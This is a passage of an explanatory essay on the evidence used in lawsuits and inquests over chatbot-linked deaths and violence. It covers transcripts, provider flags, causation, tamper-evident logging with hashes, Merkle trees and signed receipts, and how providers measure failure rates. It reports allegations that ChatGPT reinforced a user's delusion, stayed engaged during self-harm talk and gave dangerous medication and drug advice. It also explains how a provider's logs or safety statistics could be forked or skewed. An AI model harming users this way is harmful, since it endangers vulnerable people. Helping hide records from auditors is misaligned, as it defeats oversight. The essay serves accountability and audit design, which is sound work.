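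These newer powers apply only to services that the Online Safety Act regulates, mainly search engines and services where users can see each other's content. Ofcom said in November 2024 that this includes chatbots that search several websites or let users share characters with other people. A chatbot that only talks to one person and does not search may fall outside the Act. The Act could cover one feature of a product but arguably not another. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's rules on illegal content to all AI chatbots. That alone would not settle whether Ofcom could demand a dead child's transcript from every provider. If the person who died was an adult, the coroner has only the older, weaker power.

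### What can be missing from a transcript

Besides deleted chats, an export omits temporary chats and anything the person wrote under another account. A family can look for gaps by comparing the export with screenshots the person sent to friends, copies on other devices and the phone's screen-time record. If the phone shows three hours in the app on a night when the export has four short messages, something is probably missing, although the person may have left the screen open.

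Either side could also have edited its copy, but if two copies from separate sources match, that is good evidence that both are genuine. Stronger proof requires the provider to take technical measures before any dispute starts.

Even a complete and genuine transcript can mislead if people see only parts of it. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals does not show how often ChatGPT responded with help when Adam Raine's messages showed a risk of suicide. It would have done so nearly every time if he had sent 110 such messages, but usually not if he had sent 1,000. His family's excerpts include a few terrible replies, which do not show how the rest of the conversations went. It would be fairer to have readers who do not know which side is paying them go through the whole transcript, mark each message that shows a risk and record what the chatbot did next.

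The table lists the records outside the transcript that matter most and what a family can do if the provider does not disclose them.

| Missing record | What it could settle | What a family can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and hidden instructions | Which published tests and promises applied that day | Match the dates against the provider's release notes |
| Saved memory and safety summaries | What the system had stored about the user's state of mind | Photograph the memory page, which may show only part of it |
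| Classifier scores | Whether software detected a risk, and when | Run the transcript through a public scoring tool |
| Notes by human reviewers | Whether an employee read the chats and what they decided | Nothing |
| Links between accounts | Whether the user came back under another name | Search the inbox for other sign-up emails |
| Alerts | Whether the provider told anyone | Ask the police and any emergency contact |

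OpenAI offers software developers a free program that rates text for signs of self-harm, and an expert could use it to show that a message should have raised an alarm. But the program may differ from the classifier ChatGPT used at the time of the conversation. A high score today is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI could have detected the risk than that it did.

### What the provider knew

Families of people attacked by a chatbot user never had access to the account, and they most want to know whether the provider saw the danger and what it did. Most of the answer is in the provider's flags, review notes and internal messages.

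In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members and then five students and a teacher at a school. Seven families sued OpenAI in April, alleging that the company was negligent because it did not report the attacker's conversations (Michigan Public, 2026). According to one suit, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025. OpenAI deactivated the account, but the attacker opened a second one, which the company says it learned about only after the shooting.

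Thirty more suits followed in September. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the chats a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part. OpenAI has also said that it considered a referral in 2025 but concluded that the account did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious harm.

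These accounts contradict each other on a matter of fact. The company's own records of who reviewed the user's account and who made the decision would probably settle it, but the plaintiffs may never see them. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that British Columbia is a better place to hear them, and Canadian courts generally allow less exchange of evidence before trial than American ones. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that in November the company argued it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn about a patient's credible threats. If a judge accepts that argument early, the cases could end before anyone outside the company reads the review notes. The province of British Columbia has also sued, according to *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian news report from tv3.lt.

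Prosecutors in the Florida State University case could read the suspect's chats because a criminal investigation gives the state powers that private parties lack to obtain message contents. The 2025 shooting led to lawsuits from survivors and victims' families, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a subpoena to OpenAI in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*). The state sued the company in June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In late November, it asked a federal court to dismiss the amended suits too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

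To judge fairly what OpenAI could have known, an investigator would need the scores its classifiers gave these messages, the threshold for human review, and some idea of how many other users scored as high and never hurt anyone. The chats alone are not enough, because a prosecutor who already knows the outcome will notice every warning sign in them, while OpenAI's systems processed them among a very large number of other conversations, most of them harmless. Failing to single out this account would be understandable if 50,000 accounts a month had similar scores, but hard to excuse if only 20 did.

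People in danger sometimes need these records before any attack. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court for an emergency order requiring OpenAI to block her ex-boyfriend from ChatGPT, warn other potential victims, and preserve and produce his complete logs (*Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO*, 2026). She alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account in August 2025, and that the company reviewed the account but failed to warn anyone named in his chats. In its response, OpenAI said it was continuing to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in sensitive moments. The judge ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

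Other users' chats can have their own legal protection. A New York judge refused to let one party to a private lawsuit obtain an OpenAI user's ChatGPT records, ruling that they were protected legal research for the case, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). The ruling protects people who use a chatbot to prepare for litigation, so it would rarely apply to the conversations in this section.

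### Comparing conduct with promises

To claim that a chatbot failed, a family has to identify what it was supposed to do. The relevant sources include the company's usage policies, published rules for the model's behaviour, parental-control pages and statements to the press. The family needs the versions that applied on the day of the conversation, so it should save dated copies early or look for them in web archives.

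A bad reply can have different causes, and each contradicts a different promise. The model may have ignored its instructions, an advertised safeguard may not have run, or the model may have done exactly what the company told it to do. The Adams estate alleges that OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT not to challenge false premises and to stay engaged even when a conversation involved self-harm. If so, a transcript full of agreeable replies to a delusional man would be evidence that the product worked as designed, and the company's tests of whether the model follows its instructions would be irrelevant.

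According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations and send messages to human reviewers, and that it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI responds by pointing to the chatbot's referrals to outside help. Both can be true, because giving a hotline number and ending the conversation are different safeguards. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A general claim about how the model responds to a single message is therefore weak evidence of how it responded to a user who talked to it for months.

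### Did the conversation contribute to the harm?

Proving that a conversation caused harm is the hardest step, and records alone cannot do it. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

A death that follows chatbot use is weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed, because so many people use chatbots. In their petition to the San Francisco Superior Court, the families' lawyers cite OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, about one person in twelve worldwide. Roughly 720,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect and its users died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, about 60,000 of those people would be users. Many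 would have mentioned their distress to the chatbot, and their families would find painful transcripts.

The content of the conversations can be much stronger evidence, particularly if the user acted on something specific. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, reports that Bowen Wan's parents allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept their daughter alive. An investigator could compare that schedule with pharmacy records and medical tests to see whether she followed it. OpenAI has said that the case involved an older version of ChatGPT. The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, make a similar claim about drug advice, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). In both cases the plaintiffs have to show that the person relied on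 the advice and would probably have acted differently without it.

In suicide cases, the alleged influence is usually a gradual change in what someone believed. Mathias Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. The count shows that the theme was prominent, but not who kept raising it or whether it changed what the boy believed. Messages to friends, schoolwork and diaries from before and after the sessions would help show whether his beliefs changed. The family says police found no history of mental illness or family conflict and identified prolonged philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor, but the investigators' reasoning would matter more than their conclusion.

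OpenAI's main argument in the Raine case is that Adam told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he started using it. That history makes it more likely that he would have been in danger anyway, but it cannot show that the chatbot made no difference, because a bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk. California juries ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, even if it wasn't the only one. But courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold others responsible for a suicide, with exceptions that vary by state, so a family could persuade an investigator that a chatbot contributed and still lose in court.

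Coroners work to a different standard and may not decide questions of civil liability, which makes it easier for them to find that something contributed to a death. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, died in 2017 after seeing a great deal of material about depression and self-harm on social media. Meta gave the inquest thousands of posts that she had saved, liked or shared on Instagram, and in 2022 the coroner concluded that online material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". The finding came almost five years after she died and depended on the company's records.

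### Should families get access automatically?

I think it would be a mistake for providers to hand these records to the next of kin after every death, even if the records matter this much.

Deleting a conversation or using a temporary chat is some evidence that the user did not want anyone to read it. Death does not obviously cancel that wish, and living users might say less to a chatbot, or to a crisis service built on one, if they expected their parents to read it one day. The usual reply, which the German court accepted, is that families have always read the diaries and letters of the dead. But few users know what a provider has kept, so they may not be able to destroy a conversation the way they could burn a diary.

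Transcripts can also expose other people, because users paste in messages from friends and describe partners, colleagues and patients, none of whom agreed to it. The case for secrecy is otherwise weaker than it is for emails, because the law protects emails partly for the sake of the living person at the other end, and a chatbot conversation has no such person.

Some families are themselves the subject of the chats. Soelberg's were largely about his mother. If he had died and she had survived, she might have had the right to request them, and she would have read months of accusations that a chatbot had encouraged. In another family, a teenager might have truthfully described abuse by the parent who now controls the estate, and automatic access would give that parent the evidence.

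These objections apply much more to reading the records than to keeping them. A provider could be required to freeze a dead user's log for a fixed period as soon as it receives proof of death, without showing it to anyone. A coroner or court-appointed reader could then release what bears on the death and withhold the rest. This would cost money, and an outside reader could miss the significance of a remark that a parent would understand at once. The freeze would also preserve some conversations the user had tried to delete. British law already separates keeping records from reading them for some services when a child dies. Under the California proceeding's rules, a family has to become a plaintiff before it can see what the provider holds.

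## Records that show when they have been altered

Freezing a dead user's log preserves what the provider holds on the day of the freeze, which may differ from what it originally recorded. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have worked on a way to detect such changes. The provider gives others a short code for each record when it creates the record, before it has any reason to change it. Anyone who keeps the code can later use it to check whether the record has been altered.

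### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns text of any length into a code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 64-character code. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the code from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts that share a SHA-256 code, or to recover a text from its code except by guessing the text and checking. A provider can make a cryptographic commitment to a record by publishing its code or giving the code to someone else. Recomputing the code later will show whether the record has changed.

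A hash chain links records by using each record's code to calculate the next. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* gives the rule as C<sub>i</sub> = H(C<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ X<sub>i</sub>), where the code for entry i is the hash of the previous code joined to that entry's text. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are not coping, the chatbot replies without a hotline number, and the user answers. Months later, someone at the provider adds a hotline number to the reply. The table uses invented four-character codes.

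| Entry | Code that night | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user's first message | 7a1f | 7a1f |
| 2. The chatbot's reply | 3c90 | b846 |
| 3. The user's answer | e5d2 | 19fa |

The edit changes the code for entry 2. That code helps determine the code for entry 3, so the third code changes too, although nobody touched the user's answer. Anyone who wrote down e5d2 that night can tell that the record has changed. They need only the last code, however long the conversation was, because that code depends on every earlier message.

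If nobody outside the company has e5d2, the chain does not protect against the company itself, which can recalculate every code in a fraction of a second and produce a new chain with no visible break. Crosby and Wallach likewise point out that if the keeper of a log knows nobody will ever check a code, it can alter everything the code covers.

The last entry in a chained log needs extra protection. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a log in which each entry stores only the code of the entry before it. They tampered with a log of 10,000 invented entries at ten positions. The chain exposed the edits at nine positions but missed an edit to the last entry, because no later entry held its code. If a conversation stopped because the user died, the last reply may be the most important, so the provider has to send the final code somewhere the provider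 cannot reach.

### One code for millions of conversations

Long chains are unwieldy because the provider has to supply everything between an entry and the code the checker holds to prove that the entry belongs to the chain. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach put the average proof at 40 million hashes, while their own design needed 3,100 bytes.

Their design builds on the Merkle tree, which hashes each record, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one code, the root, is left. Suppose a provider has eight conversations in a day and publishes the root that night. Let h3 stand for the code of conversation 3, h34 for the hash of h3 and h4 joined, and so on. To prove that conversation 3 was one of the eight, the provider supplies its text and the codes h4, h12 and h5678.

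| Step | What the checker hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text of conversation 3 | h3 |
| 2 | h3 with h4 (supplied) | h34 |
| 3 | h12 (supplied) with h34 | h1234 |
| 4 | h1234 with h5678 (supplied) | The root |

If the result matches the published root, conversation 3 was one of the eight and its text has not changed. The checker does not read the other seven. Each doubling of the log adds one code to the proof, so a log of a billion conversations would need 30 codes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

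The same tree can show that a provider has only added to its log. If the log held conversations 1 to 4 on Monday and all eight on Tuesday, someone who kept Monday's root, h1234, needs only h5678 to check Tuesday's root against it. If hashing the two together gives Tuesday's root, Monday's conversations are all still there, unchanged and in the same order.

Such logs could also help verify claims about rates. Crosby and Wallach let each entry carry a label, such as "important", and build the labels into the codes at every level of the tree. The log's keeper can then return all entries with a given label and prove that none are missing. If a provider labelled crisis sessions and published the root every night, it could not later drop the ones that went badly before calculating a failure rate. But the method assumes the labels are correct, and here they would come from the provider's own classifier,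 which can miss sessions.

### Receipts for single messages

Even with a published root, the family still depends on the provider for the transcript and the proof. A signed receipt gives the user some evidence of their own. The provider digitally signs the receipt with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The web already has a system that works partly like this. Certificate Transparency keeps public logs of the certificates that vouch for websites, so that a site's owner can spot a certificate that somebody else obtained in its name. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain that a log returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later request proof that the certificate is in the log's tree, and failure to provide that proof is evidence of a fault. A user with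 a signed receipt for a chatbot's reply would be in a similar position if the provider later said it had no such reply.

Encrypted messaging offers another model, called message franking, which Facebook developed for Messenger. The company cannot read encrypted messages unless a user reports one, according to Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023), so it needs some way to tell a genuine report from an invented one. The basic steps are:

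1. The sender's app picks a random key and uses it to compute a hash of the message that nobody can reproduce without the key.
2. It encrypts the message and the key together, and sends them to the company along with the hash.
3. The company cannot read the message, but it signs the hash and passes everything on.
4. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that the hash fits. If it does not fit, the app rejects the message.
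5. To report the message, the recipient sends the company the text, the key, the hash and the signature, and the company checks that they match.

The recipient has now proved what the sender wrote, and the rest of the conversation is still unreadable to the company.

The details are easy to get wrong. Messenger used a faster method for images and videos, and *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) showed that a malicious user could exploit it to send an abusive image that the recipient could see but not successfully report.

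A chatbot receipt would be simpler than Messenger's system in one way, because the provider can already read the messages. But Messenger's signature only has to convince Meta, which decides what to do about the sender. A chatbot provider writes the reply, delivers it and keeps the record, so its receipt has to convince someone else, such as a coroner. The provider usually also writes the app that would check the receipt. The Messenger attack suggests that a receipt could look valid on the user's screen and fail later, so it would be safer for an independent program, such as a browser extension, to check each one as it arrives.

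Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, designed a system of this kind for chatbots, citing the Raine case as one reason. It hashes each message and reply together with the model's name and settings, any uploaded files, the time and the previous hash. If the user asks for a different answer or edits an old message, the chain splits into branches and keeps both. A Merkle tree combines the branches of each conversation, and another combines all the conversations in the account. The provider and the user both sign the account's root, and the user's device stores the latest signed version. In tests with exchanges of about 21 kilobytes each, the extra data was 0.9% of the size of the text, and most updates took about nine milliseconds. However, the researchers tested a prototype on a single machine, without network delays or a real model.

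Because the root covers the whole account, it would help with the argument about context in the Raine case. A family could show that a conversation was genuine, and the provider could not leave out another without detection. If the account's tree listed eleven conversations from the last night and the provider handed over ten, the gap would be obvious. But the receipt would not force the provider to hand over anything, so it would not have given the Adams estate the chats that the estate says OpenAI withheld.

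The VCT record leaves out standing instructions and classifier scores. A provider could include a hash of these in each receipt. The user would learn nothing from the hash, but a court could later order the provider to produce the originals and check them against the hash.

VCT keeps receipts on the user's devices. If the user dies, the family may not be able to unlock the phone to get them. The estate can check a signed root without the user's password, but it needs a copy of the root. The provider could email the root to the user each day, deposit it with a third party, or send it to a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's. The root contains none of the conversation, so the parent would not learn from it what the teenager wrote. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes encrypting each receipt so that only its owner can read it and publishing it in a public log. The family would then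 need the owner's key instead of the phone.

A receipt may also hurt the person who holds it. In Xing and colleagues' design, users sign the record too, so that neither side can deny what is in it. They mention a federal criminal case, *United States v. Rinderknecht*, in which investigators cited the defendant's ChatGPT queries as evidence of his intent. If a teenager's signed transcript leaked, the signatures would prove it was real. A provider could reduce this risk by signing only its own replies, but a reply often repeats much of what the user said. If receipts became common, courts might also give less weight to families who have only screenshots.

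Receipts could also help providers, who could use them to show that a doctored transcript was fake. One of the threats Xing and colleagues want to stop is a user framing the company with false evidence.

### Flight recorders for AI

In 2026, researchers proposed several tamper-evident logs for language models, mostly for agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in other software. The proposals differ mainly in who vouches for the log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, includes a small working version that the operator runs itself. It links records of events, such as approvals to deploy a model, in a chain, and a checking program reports the first entry where the chain breaks. A chatbot provider could use such a log to support a process claim, such as which model had approval on the day of a death. *Agent Trust Infrastructure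 (ATI)* (2026) adds the organisation's signature to each entry. In *Notarized Agents*, the signature comes from a witness to the action, such as the service the agent contacted, rather than from the agent's operator. This works when an agent buys something from a shop, because the shop can sign, but a private session has no such witness.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder notes which safety checks examined each action, what they decided and which version of the policy applied. This information would be especially useful for crisis conversations. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that no self-harm detection was triggered. If Google had kept such an entry for each of Gemini's replies and published a root every night, the entries would be strong evidence about whether he is right. The recorder encrypts each entry's contents with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out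 of a thousand can get only those three keys. The protection fails if a court compels the company to hand over the key from which it derives a whole batch of these keys.

None of these logs is as independent as an aircraft's flight recorder. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log that an AI operator keeps about its own system, even a tamper-evident one, to the crew's own logbook. The paper proposes pairing the log with a sealed component in the operator's hardware, which would show that the expected software was writing the entries.

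According to Xing and colleagues, chatbot platforms as of June 2026 offered no reliable way to verify what a model had generated, in what context and when. Some business software has some of the needed features. Amazon's CloudTrail gives cloud customers chained hashes that show whether log files have changed, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that customers have to trust Amazon, which runs the service. Microsoft's Purview logs Copilot conversations for auditing. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but does not explicitly require the records to be tamper-evident.

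### Missing entries and double sets of books

These methods protect a record once the provider commits to it. They cannot show that the record was true when the provider wrote it, or that the provider recorded everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If a self-harm classifier never ran, or ran and left no entry, the chain will still pass every check.

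Providers could make omissions riskier by recording a classifier result for every reply, even if the result is "did not run". A company that wanted to hide a flag would then have to write a false entry, which an employee or an internal message might contradict. To discourage omissions from the visible conversation, the user's app could refuse to display a reply without a receipt. Certificate Transparency similarly aims, in the long term, for browsers to reject certificates that are not in any log.

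Some of the older methods also assume an honest operator. Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for a machine that an attacker might capture, and it protects entries written before the capture. That protection doesn't help when the provider's own conduct is in question, because the provider controls the log from the first entry. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's keeper is untrustworthy throughout, which fits chatbots better, but their method still needs at least one honest auditor.

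A provider could also keep two versions of a log and show the root of one to the user and the root of the other to an auditor. Each version would pass every check on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log could do this to users of Certificate Transparency, and they say each log must therefore be considered a trusted third party. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten forked versions of a log, checking the chain and the Merkle tree detected none of them. Comparing the forks with roots the team had already posted to a public blockchain exposed all ten.

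The remedy is for people to compare roots. In VCT, a user's devices exchange signed roots with each other, and two conflicting roots signed by the provider prove misconduct. Someone who uses only one phone has nothing to compare, but a parent could also receive the daily root and supply a second copy. The provider could also publish one root for everybody, for instance in a newspaper, as Crosby and Wallach suggest for time-stamping documents. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, posting one root to the Ethereum blockchain costs about $7, however many conversations it covers. Daily posting would cost about $2,500 a year, which a provider could easily afford.

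A daily root gives the provider up to a day to alter a conversation before the root covers it. That is probably acceptable in most suicide cases, because the provider is unlikely to hear of the death so quickly, but after a mass shooting it might know within hours. Signing each reply as the app displays it would close this gap.

If the provider loses the transcript and nobody else has a copy, even a perfect commitment proves only that some record existed.

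### Deleting the text and keeping the code

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks every code after it, so the usual solution is to put only codes in the chain and store the text elsewhere, where the provider can erase it without disturbing the chain. In VCT, deleting a conversation replaces its root with a new code, made by hashing a deletion label, the old root and the time of deletion. The account's record still shows that a conversation existed and when it was deleted, but not what it said. If a provider erased a conversation three weeks after the user died, the family could see when that happened.

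Crosby and Wallach's labels allow a provider to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else. A provider could use this to show that it had deleted only the entries for conversations its 30-day policy covered, but it could not prove that the text of those conversations was gone.

The code left behind after a message is deleted may still reveal what the message said, because many messages to chatbots are short and predictable. Anyone who has the code can hash thousands of likely messages and look for a match. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed records of requests to language models, describes this risk for its own codes. The standard defence is to add a long random value to each message before hashing it. If the provider erases the random value along with the text, guessing no longer works. Another way to erase the text is to encrypt it and destroy the key,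 but Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that the provider must also destroy the master material, or it could derive the same key again.

It is unsettled whether this satisfies the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, with exceptions that include data needed for legal claims. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys is enough, because that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can be linked to a person. Once its random value is destroyed, a code in a tree with millions of others is hard to link to anyone. It is less clear that VCT's deletion record complies, because it sits in a named person's account and shows that they deleted a conversation at a particular time, which could be sensitive even without the text.

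The random value is also needed to use a surviving copy as evidence. If a user took a screenshot of a reply and then deleted the chat, the family could prove the words were genuine by hashing them with the random value. A provider could let the user decide whether to keep that option by storing the random value in the receipt on the user's phone and erasing its own copy when the user deletes the chat. A user who wanted the conversation gone for good would then have to delete the receipt as well.

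## How companies measure their own chatbots

To calculate a failure rate from its chat logs, even unaltered ones, a provider has to decide which conversations involved a person at risk and which replies were good enough, and it can get either decision wrong. The most detailed public account of a company doing this is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

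### From a definition to a percentage

OpenAI first maps the possible harms and writes a guide to each, which it calls a taxonomy. The guide describes the signs that a conversation is sensitive and the replies OpenAI does and does not want. Outside clinicians review the definitions. OpenAI then looks for matching conversations in real traffic, grades the replies against the guide, retrains the model and measures again. Before releasing a model, it also runs separate tests on deliberately difficult conversations.

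The table gives the main results. "August" and "October" are two versions of GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. GPT-4o is an older model.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in traffic since August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
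| Fall in undesired replies on hard conversations, October against GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% (n=677) | 52% (n=630) | 42% (n=507) |
| Compliance on more than 1,000 hard test conversations, August then October | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

At the time, 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users was over a million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the weekly total above 900 million. The same share would now be about 1.35 million people, though the share may have changed.

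OpenAI used different criteria for its two suicide percentages. It counted users who showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, but it counted messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, a much broader category. Dividing one figure by the other therefore does not show how many such messages a person in crisis sends.

The weekly figure of 0.15% is also not enough to determine how many regular users have such a conversation within a year. The yearly share would be roughly 0.15% if the same people had these conversations every week, and about 7.5% if a different 0.15% of users had them each week. The real share is probably somewhere in between.

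OpenAI reported the 65% fall in non-compliant replies without a starting rate, so it could mean a drop from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. If a million people a week each received one reply that mattered, those two cases would leave 70,000 bad replies a week or 7,000. One good reason to publish only the relative change is that some measurement errors cancel out. If OpenAI's system overlooks the same share of crises before and after an update, the ratio between the two failure rates can still be about right when both rates are wrong. But readers can't tell from the ratio how safe the product is now.

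### The arithmetic of rare events

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures a lot because the conversations are so rare. For example, if 500 of a million messages (0.05%) show signs of suicidal thinking, a classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag about 5,450 messages, nearly eleven times the true number. These error rates are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own with the estimates.

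| | Signs present | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | About 5,000 | About 5,450 |
| Not flagged | 50 | About 994,500 | About 994,550 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct. This share is the classifier's precision. Its recall, the share of real cases it finds, is 90%. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In this example, a company that simply counted flags would report that 0.55% of messages were real cases, eleven times the true share.

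A second check removes most of the false alarms. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check in Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. A fast program flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then confirms or rejects each flag. If the second check threw out 99% of the false alarms above and kept 95% of the real cases, about 90% of the remaining flags would be correct.

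Recall is much harder to check, because nobody reads the messages that the classifier misses. In the example there are 50 of them among 994,550 unflagged messages, or one in about 20,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged messages picked at random would almost certainly find none. If the company believes that its classifier finds 90% of cases when it really finds half, the classifier would find 250 cases. The company would scale that up to about 280 and report 0.028% of messages instead of 0.05%.

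These errors affect the measured failure rate. Suppose the chatbot replies badly to 45 of the 450 messages that the classifier correctly flagged, and well to all the false alarms. The failure rate is then 10% among correctly flagged messages but 0.8% among all flagged messages. The 50 missed messages are probably the indirectly worded ones, which the chatbot is also more likely to misread. If it replied badly to half of them, the true rate would be 70 failures in 500, or 14%. A provider could arrive at any of these percentages without falsifying records.

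Stamatis and colleagues, four of whom work for Slingshot AI, show the same effect in real data. They took 20,000 conversations from Ash users who had agreed to research use, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thinking or self-injury. If it found signs that Ash's own classifier had missed, two clinical psychologists read the conversation, and a third settled disagreements. Among users who had received no crisis resources, they found three cases of self-injury risk and none of suicide risk. Those three cases are 0.015% of all the conversations, or 0.38% of those the language model had flagged.

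The researchers call this a lower bound. If the language model and the classifier both missed a conversation, no psychologist saw it. The rule for sending conversations to the psychologists changed between batches, from at least one flag in the four readings to at least three, so the December half had a weaker check. The study counted a failure only when the user got no crisis resources, so an unhelpful reply below a hotline banner counted as a success.

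### What counts as a failure

Changing which messages count as relevant can change the failure rate even if the chatbot stays the same. Suppose that of the 500 relevant messages, 100 are explicit and 400 are indirect, and that the chatbot handles 2% of the explicit ones and 20% of the indirect ones badly. Its failure rate is about 16%. If the company counts only explicit messages the next year, the rate falls to 2%.

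Published results already depend on such choices. Stamatis and colleagues also put 30 questions about suicide to Ash and several OpenAI models, asking each question 100 times, and used a language model to judge whether each reply answered directly. GPT-5 did 54.4% of the time and Ash 11.3%, and the researchers' summary presents these as rates of enabling or harmful content. But clinicians had rated some of the questions as very low risk, and GPT-5 answered those directly every time, which is arguably what it should do. It never directly answered the six questions rated highest risk, though it directly answered the five rated one step lower 34% of the time. GPT-5's failure rate on this test therefore depends on which questions count.

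Companies also change definitions for good reasons. Anthropic revised its definitions for a 2025 study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations after finding that a pilot sample included many requests to write content. Someone who wants dialogue for a sad character is not confiding in the chatbot, so excluding those requests made the study more accurate. The change would also have made any comparison with the pilot misleading.

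### Who decides that a reply was good

OpenAI says that more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the replies of different models and advising on the approach. When they judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability.

How good 74% agreement is depends on how often the clinicians would have agreed by chance. If each clinician called half of the replies undesirable at random, two of them would agree 50% of the time. If each called a fifth undesirable at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be barely better than chance. The clinicians were rating difficult cases, so some disagreement is natural, and they might agree more often on a random sample of crisis conversations.

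The comparison with GPT-4o is still useful despite this disagreement. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, which fits OpenAI's statement that specialists reviewed more than 1,800 replies, so each sample probably includes replies from both models. On suicide and self-harm, that would be about 315 replies per model. If 30% of GPT-4o's replies were undesirable, a 52% fall would reduce that to about 14%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But disagreement this large makes small gaps between models hard to interpret. If experts dispute one verdict in four, a rise from 91% to 93% may only reflect whose judgement the grader follows.

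Language models grade the replies in the large tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which came out on the same day as the post. (A system card is the safety document that a company publishes with a model.) The main measure is whether a reply contains anything that OpenAI's policies disallow. For psychosis and mania, the addendum gives scores of 27.3% for the August version and 92.6% for the October version. The post gives matching figures but describes them as compliance with OpenAI's "desired behaviors". Those may be different standards, since a reply could avoid everything the policies forbid and still never suggest that the person talk to anybody.

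### Why tests and traffic disagree

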